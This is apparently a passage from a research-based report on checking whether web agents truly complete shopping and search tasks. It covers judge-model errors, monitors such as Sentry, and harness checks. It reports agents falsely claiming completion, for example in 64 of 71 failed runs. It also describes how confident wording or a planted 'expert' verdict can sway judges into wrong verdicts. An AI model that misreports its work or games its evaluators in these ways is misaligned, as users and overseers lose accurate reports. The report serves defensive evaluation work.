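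A judge can still save work if evaluators reuse one set of labels for many agents, but this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, which is doubtful. The assumption of constant error rates can fail even for a single agent. Rosset and colleagues report that WebJudge, Online-Mind2Web's own verifier, passed 32.2% of 298 runs by Fara-7B. With the rates from the 106 labelled runs, the corrected success rate would be (0.322 − 0.40) / 0.48, or −16%. A negative success rate is impossible, so WebJudge must have passed a smaller share of the failures in the 298 runs than in the labelled runs.

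The correction also needs error rates for the same thing the evaluator is counting. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, notes that it measured its judge's sensitivity for each pattern of error, although the formula required it for each turn of a conversation. For web agents, CUAVerifierBench gives error rates for whole runs, so an evaluator can't use them to correct a count of false claims about filters. None of the studies here measures a judge's error rates on such claims separately.

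In one batch from *Catching One in Five*, the judge reported no problems. No correction to a reported rate of zero can recover the number of problems the judge missed, and only human labels could show whether it missed any.

Even when the correction works, it estimates the total number of successes without correcting individual verdicts. If it reduces WebJudge's 54 passes to an estimated 30 successes, the evaluator still doesn't know which passes were wrong.

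### Confident language as evidence

Judges sometimes pass failed runs because they accept the agent's claim of success. Advani tested this with five judge models on 295 customer-service conversations, in which the agent had succeeded, falsely claimed success or admitted failure. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success. The best score was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on it.

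Advani converted each judge's verdict and stated confidence into a failure score from 0 to 1, then compared how the agent's wording affected the scores from three of the judges. Failure scores were 0.27–0.36 lower when the agent closed with confident language than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Even among failed conversations alone, the judges consistently gave lower failure scores when the agent falsely claimed success than when it admitted failure. An agent that admits it couldn't apply a price filter may therefore get a worse grade than one that falsely says it did.

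Removing the agent's final message raised one judge's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64 but helped most of the others little or not at all, so the wording of that message can't fully explain the judges' errors. In the app tasks, where agents wrote no closing message, judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of completion. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in confident language changed about 20–25% of verdicts, which suggests that an agent could deliberately mislead judges this way.

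A simple classifier that used only word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC dropped to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier is useful for choosing which runs a person should read, but it doesn't check whether the claims are true.

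Advani's judges read conversations and lists of commands, so the results may not transfer directly to screenshots. Lù and colleagues provide some evidence from web agents, using judges that received the agent's reasoning and actions along with the final page. When they removed the page, the precision of a judge using GPT-4o mini fell only from 64.5% with a screenshot to 60.7%, so the judge was evidently basing its verdicts mostly on the agent's own account.

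### Agreement bias

Judges that never read the agent's words are too lenient as well. Andrade and colleagues had 14 model configurations judge about 1,300 runs of web and desktop tasks from screenshots and actions, without any text written by the agent. The models passed between 22% (GPT-5) and 66% (Gemini 2.5 Lite) of the failed runs, a tendency the paper calls *agreement bias*. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' scripts, which the researchers had corrected and checked against human labels from another study.

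In one case, the user wanted the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product, clicked the first result and put it in the basket. A judge passed the run and wrote a justification, although the agent had not sorted or filtered anything.

Taking a majority vote among several of the judge's verdicts barely helped, because the judge was right only about half the time on failed web runs. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but not a mistake the judge makes most of the time. The bias was worse when the judge had to choose between success and failure than when it could also answer "partial success", which is another reason to allow more than two verdicts.

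Andrade and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a successful run would involve. It then reads the full run and grades it with that description in view. This reduced the false positive rate from 60% to 35% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 22% to 13% for GPT-5, whose false negative rate rose by only one point. The method resembles writing the conditions before reading the run, and presumably works for the same reason.

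Some of the successes the two-step judge rejects are debatable. A benchmark script may pass an agent that buys the first search result if that product happens to be the cheapest. The judge rejects such a run because the agent never confirmed that the price was the lowest. The test counts this rejection as a judge error, even though the agent's claim that the product was the cheapest would have been unsupported.

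The bias was also worse for stronger agents. If that pattern continues, error rates measured on Fara-7B will underestimate how often judges mark current agents' failures as successes.

### A judge that checks and then gives in

Judges can be misled even when they can inspect the result themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and open files, on tasks involving databases, files, software and web research. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task.

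In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there, and then failed the run because the supposed expert had failed it. In 67–75% of their harmful verdict changes, the two Claude judges likewise investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. They changed their verdicts somewhat more often in the runs where they had investigated longer.

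The study did not directly test a web agent's notes, which are a different kind of prior verdict. The added sentence had about half as much effect in the middle of the record, where an agent's "all filters applied" would usually be. An offhand remark that the writer had "only skimmed" the run still overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to push towards failure than towards success, so this bias can also make judges wrongly fail runs.

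Telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful changes from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it also reduced the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that the added sentence corrected, from 30% to 12%. A simpler precaution is to withhold any earlier verdict, including the agent's completion signal, until the judge has recorded its own.

### Errors in the human labels

All these measurements treat the human label as correct, but people make mistakes too. When an expert on Rosset's team rechecked 30 runs that the *AGENTREWARDBENCH* annotators had labelled successful, the expert rejected 8. Some of these rejections may reflect different standards for success rather than mistakes by the annotators.

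The question evaluators ask human raters also matters. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three raters judge how satisfying 150 customer-service conversations were, without knowing whether the agent had done the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). The raters agreed closely with one another, so agreement among raters does not prove that their labels track success. To measure false claims, evaluators have to ask raters whether the evidence supports each claim, not whether the reply seems good.

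In the informed stage of CUAVerifierBench, the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons, then changed 34 of their outcome judgments. They changed 31 from success to failure and two to success, all in agreement with the verifier. The remaining change went against the verifier's verdict.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. The annotator who overlooked the cheaper Porsche could see it in the results after reading the verifier's output. The same person rechecked the UPS run and found that no screenshot showed the listed services. The published rates imply that the annotators still passed six runs that the verifier had failed, so they didn't accept all of its verdicts. Most changes were from pass to fail, partly because there were more disagreements of that kind to begin with. In the blind stage, the verifier had failed about 18 runs that most annotators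 passed, and passed about 4 that most annotators failed.

Deference could still explain some of the changes, since an annotator who sees a detailed list of faults may accept it without checking each fault, much as Brown's judges did. Nobody showed the annotators a wrong verdict with plausible reasons, so we can't tell from the study whether evidence or confidence persuaded them. The two annotators also agreed with each other only slightly more often afterwards (82.5%, up from 79.6%).

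The verifier's score depends heavily on which human labels it is compared with. The published rates imply that 29 of the 106 runs were successes under the blind labels, and that the verifier missed 18 of them (62%). Under the informed labels, only 17 runs were successes, and the verifier missed 6 (35%). The verifier's verdicts were the same in both comparisons. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this holds only for the informed labels. In the blind stage, Cohen's kappa was 0.57 between the annotators and 0.39 between the annotators and the verifier.

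New reviewers could settle much of this by rechecking the 34 changed judgments, using the screenshots that the verifier relied on but without seeing its verdict or reasons. If they also mark the 31 runs as failures, the changes were corrections and the lower miss rate is correct. A second group could review runs known to be good, along with invented reasons for marking them as failures. This would show how often people accept a verifier's wrong verdict.

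## Checking during the run, before the agent reports

If the agent notices that the price filter is missing while the results page is still open, it can press Apply and continue, but a judge model that finds the error after the run can only mark the run as failed.

### Reading back each filter

An agent or its harness can use the following procedure to apply the checks from the earlier sections during a search. Steps 1 to 4 apply after every filter or sort action, and the last two apply at the end of the search.

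1. Wait for the page to finish loading, then take a fresh observation. Keep the previous one for comparison.
2. Read the active value from something that changes only after the site has applied the filter, such as a filter label or the web address.
3. Compare it with the value the user required, including both ends of a range.
4. Confirm that the results changed. If they didn't, find out why before doing anything else.
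5. Open the chosen item's page and check every attribute the user asked for, with the required options selected.
6. Report each condition as met, not met or not shown, and give the evidence.

The wait in step 1 guards against acting while a loading indicator is still showing. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which trains a model to criticise an agent's actions, lists this as a typical error.

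Models sometimes get step 3 wrong, even though it looks simple. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which a model had to bring a connection up to at least 200 megabits per second, but declared the task done when the measured speed was 27.5. Comparing two numbers takes no judgement, so the harness should do it in code wherever it can extract the value from the page.

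An unchanged list in step 4 warrants a closer look but doesn't prove failure. In the WebShop run described earlier, a monitor's warning about an unchanged page led the agent to lose its correct selections. If the count stays the same after a price filter, the agent can sort by highest price. If the top car costs less than the limit, every car in the list does too, whether or not the filter is on. The agent can then truthfully say that all results are within budget, but it still needs a label or an address to say that the filter is active.

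### The procedure on the used hybrid

Here is the used-hybrid search again, with a read-back after each action. The counts other than 64 are new inventions.

| Action | Active value the agent reads back | Number of cars | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set fuel type | Label: Hybrid | 2,150 → 380 | Matches |
| Set model years | Label: 2018–2021 | 380 → 140 | Matches |
| Set distance | Label: within 50 miles | 140 → 64 | Matches |
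| Type 20,000 in the price box | No price label | 64 → 64 | Fails |
| Press Apply | Label: up to $20,000 | 64 → 41 | Matches |
| Sort by lowest price | Sorting: lowest price | 41 → 41 | Matches; sorting changes only the order |

The fourth row catches the missing step. An agent that read back only the price box would have moved on.

Step 6 catches the other error, the missed $17,250 car on page two, which reading back the filters would not have caught. The agent has to give evidence for "no qualifying car costs less" and has none. An accurate entry would be "not shown: read one page of two, sorted by best match". From that entry, the agent can work out that it should sort the list by price. It then finds the $17,250 car at the top, opens its page and confirms the fuel type, year, price and distance.

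None of the studies below tests this whole sequence on shopping filters. They test parts of it, usually on other tasks.

### When the agent checks its own work

OpenAI's Operator, tested in 2025, shows that an agent can catch this kind of error unaided. Asked for black men's blazers in size M on the Uniqlo site, it clicked blue instead of black, then corrected the mistake. Xue and colleagues report that Operator routinely rechecked the task's requirements and fixed missing or wrong filters, and they count this among the reasons it did better than the other five agents. They did not test a version of Operator without this rechecking, so it is unknown how much it helped.

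The same agent missed its own wrong year range in the Mercedes-Benz search, so its rechecking was evidently less reliable than the blazer example might suggest. Operator was also slow. It took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, while the other agents took about as many as a person. Some hard tasks took Operator up to 44 minutes. It spent much of the extra time exploring the sites, so checking doesn't account for all of the delay.

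Asking an agent whether it is sure is a much weaker check than having it look again. Wang and colleagues collected cases in which six models had reported a task as completed when a step was still outstanding, then asked each model what stage the task had reached. In all 820 cases, the model again answered "completed". Even with the earlier wrong answer removed from the record, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. When models had instead left out a required report, asking for it produced the correct stage in 98% of 2,654 requests, though the correct answer was always that the model still needed information from the user.

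These were scripted conversations about scheduling and customer support, and the question did not come with a new observation. A web agent that takes a fresh screenshot has new evidence. In a read-back, the agent should first copy out what the page shows and only then decide whether the filter is on.

Users also cannot count on the agent to report its own failures. *CURA* (2026) studies an agent that fully solves four out of five desktop tasks. The agent claimed completion in 64 of its 71 failed runs and declared failure in none of the 71.

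### Sentry, a monitor that steps in

A second program can watch the run and intervene. Sentry, by Ji and colleagues, examines the proposed action and the agent's five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and observation. It handles two kinds of problem differently:

- If the agent proposes an action that the site cannot carry out, Sentry asks for a valid replacement.
- If the agent is looping, stalled or relying on something the page hasn't shown, Sentry describes the problem and adds up to five short lessons from earlier recoveries.

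After giving the second kind of advice, Sentry reads the next ten rounds to judge whether the agent recovered. It stores a new lesson only if it decides the agent did, and it is never given the benchmark's score.

Several lessons learned on WebShop resemble the read-back procedure. They include the rules against claiming unseen attributes and a rule that when an agent needs to check a size, colour, material or price, its next action should be the specific click or search that can verify it.

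Sentry raised a small model's average partial-credit score on 100 WebShop tasks from 0.170 to 0.468. The best rival monitor reached 0.264. Ji and colleagues also copied 200 runs when Sentry was about to give advice, then continued one copy with the advice and one without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the advised copies and 33.5% of the others. The advised copy had the higher final score in 74 pairs and the lower in 25, and the rest tied. This is good evidence that the advice itself helps.

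For someone worried about wrong purchases, however, the detailed results are much less reassuring:

| 100 WebShop tasks | Purchases | Fully correct | Not fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Sentry | 79 | 14 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with Sentry | 92 | 12 | 80 |

The agents mostly failed by never buying anything, and Sentry got them to buy. Correct purchases roughly doubled, but purchases that missed at least one requirement nearly quadrupled. Some of the lessons may have contributed to the wrong purchases. One lesson is that an agent with only one or two actions left should prefer an available purchase to further searching, and it doesn't repeat the condition that the product must meet the requirements. That advice is sensible on a benchmark that gives partial credit, but a person spending their own money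 would usually rather have no product than the wrong one.

Intervening too often also does harm. When Ji and colleagues removed the test for whether the agent needed help, so that Sentry gave advice at every scheduled check, the average score fell to 0.136, below that of the agent working alone. In a separate comparison, putting all the lessons permanently in the agent's instructions lowered the score from 0.364 to 0.296, so a long list of warnings at the start of a task does not replace a check at the right moment.

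Sentry might catch the used-hybrid error, since the page doesn't support the statement "price entered, filters done". But its window covers only five rounds. If the agent didn't claim that the filter was on until its final reply, much later, the screenshot without the price label would no longer be in the window. Lengthening the window to 15 rounds made the WebShop scores worse.

### When the harness works out the status

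The harness, rather than the model, can also determine whether the task is finished. However, Wang and colleagues found that 13 of 17 widely used frameworks for building agents normally stop on a signal that the model generates.

They then measured how accurate such signals are. In their main test, on the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, models had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose correctly at more than 90% of the points before they had acted and at almost 90% after the task was complete, but at only 6% and 12% of the points in between. Most of their mid-task errors named a stage that had already passed, and so understated their progress.

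Newer models err at a different stage, after the task is complete. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task point but at only 48% of the points after completion, where it kept reporting unfinished work. The original scoring program rejected the format of its tags, so these figures come from more lenient scoring. Excess caution at the end is the safer error for a shopper, but a harness that waits for "completed" may keep the agent running unnecessarily.

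The signal can also change while the task stays the same. In a second test of 12 scripted scenarios, the researchers removed a tool needed for the next step and told the model that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have meant "nothing is left for me to do", but a user who reads "completed" would not know that.

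A third experiment let different signals control when a run ended. Eight models attempted 12 two-step tasks six times each, giving 576 runs per version:

| What ended the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's progress tag, or its absence | 40.8% |
| A turn in which the model called no tool | 53.8% |
| The harness's own record, with a brief prompt to continue | 40.8% |
| The harness's own record, with a prompt that also allowed default values | 81.1% |

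The two bottom rows differ only in the wording of the prompt, which accounts for 40 points, so the last row is weaker evidence for the harness than it looks. False completion tags ended 1.6% of the runs in the first version, while missing tags ended 22.7%. The experiment therefore shows that a run can fail because of how it ends, but not that false claims were the main cause. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's progress report is "useful as diagnostic evidence but unsafe as the sole authority" where trusted events can supply the same information. The 820 repeated errors support the second half of that conclusion better than the completion rates do.

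*Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) tests a harness of this kind, CommitJIT, on office software. CommitJIT, a product of Abrich's company, checks the result whenever the agent saves, sends or submits something. It reads the screen afterwards and, where possible, reopens the record, looks at it from a separate session or queries the system directly. If it can't confirm the result, it stops and asks a person.

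On 52 runs of hospital administration tasks, CommitJIT reduced unnoticed errors from 32 to 1. But it handed 45 of the runs to a person, including 17 that had been correct, and the number of tasks completed and verified without help fell from 20 to 6. On 16 business-software tasks, unnoticed errors fell from 5 to 0 and verified completions rose from 11 to 13, although the sample is too small to rule out chance.

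CommitJIT would not check the price filter, because it treats searching and filtering as harmless navigation. That makes sense for a hospital record, where damage occurs only when the agent saves something. In a search, the result is the agent's answer, which a wrong filter can spoil even if the agent saves nothing. A harness for shopping would need to check filter and sort actions too.

*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a program that checks conditions such as selected options and saved settings before an agent's action goes through. The program uses only the browser operations that the agent already has, so it would not need a shop's cooperation.

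### Who should do the checking

| | The agent itself | A separate model | The harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | An extra observation and some reasoning | Extra model calls, from one to dozens per run | Little per check, but someone must write the rules for each site |
| Delay | One more turn per check | Seconds to minutes | Milliseconds once the page has loaded |
| False alarms | Unmeasured for filters | Common if it intervenes at every step | Rare for exact values, common when the evidence is on another page |
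| Blind spots | Shares all of the agent's own | Shares many if it uses the same model or reads the agent's notes | Misses anything without a readable value, such as a clean interior |

The time and computation that a separate model adds vary widely. Sentry used 54% more text than the agent alone and added about seven seconds per WebShop task, though it saved time on some longer tasks by ending loops. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a much more thorough checker that makes tens of calls per run and recommends it for selecting training data rather than for use while somebody waits. The word-frequency classifier that Advani tested is 3,300 times faster than a judge model, but it can only flag a suspicious run.

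The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps checked. Abrich calculates that a checker with a 5% false alarm rate per step will raise at least one false alarm in 72% of 25-step runs, since 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 0.72. If it checks only the five filter and sort actions in the used-hybrid search, the chance is 23%. Both figures assume independent errors. False alarms matter most when an alarm stops the run, because one that only prompts a second look adds only one observation.

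A separate model can miss errors too. Sentry uses the same model to act, detect problems and judge recovery, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation. Human reviewers agreed with 86% of its decisions about whether to intervene, so checks by the same model can still be useful. But if the model can't tell which colour of a switch means "on", a second copy of it probably can't either. Andrade and colleagues warn that judge models tend to approve what an agent did, and that this can also harm supervision during a run. The monitor in *CURA* estimates the risk of failure from the agent's behaviour instead of relying on the agent's account. It has a limit on false alarms set in advance and gives a median warning of 31 steps. However, a forgotten click on Apply in a short, orderly run might not look unusual enough to trigger it.

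The harness is the best choice for checking filters wherever the page has a label, address or count that a program can read. The agent has to check the rest, and a separate model is worth using mainly just before an irreversible step.

### Before a purchase, without access to the harness

Most people who use a web agent can't change its harness, but they can write the instruction so that the agent stops before it buys. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes training an agent to consult the user at such points, with a judge model that checks whether the task needs an irreversible action and whether the user explicitly authorised it. Under that rule, "buy the cheapest one" may count as permission, while "find the cheapest one, and do not buy anything" does not.

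The instruction can also ask for evidence. For the used hybrid, a user might add: "For each requirement, say whether it is met, not met or not shown, and where you saw it. Copy the active filters and the sort order exactly as the page shows them, and give me links to the results and the car." An agent can still invent the evidence, but a specific false statement is easier to check than "all filters are applied".

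The user should then open both links in their own browser. On the car's page, they can check its price, year and fuel type, and its distance if the site has the right postcode. On the results page, they should set any filter that isn't active, sort by lowest price and look at the first few cars to see whether a cheaper one qualifies. The link may open without a filter that the agent applied, but setting it again takes a few seconds.

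If something doesn't match, the user can tell the agent to return to the results page and copy out the filter labels, or start a new session with the requirements and the link but without the first agent's reply. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" is unlikely to help.

When buying goods online, the agent should read the order summary last. It shows the size, colour, quantity and delivery charge the shop will use, and options the agent selected earlier may have disappeared by then.
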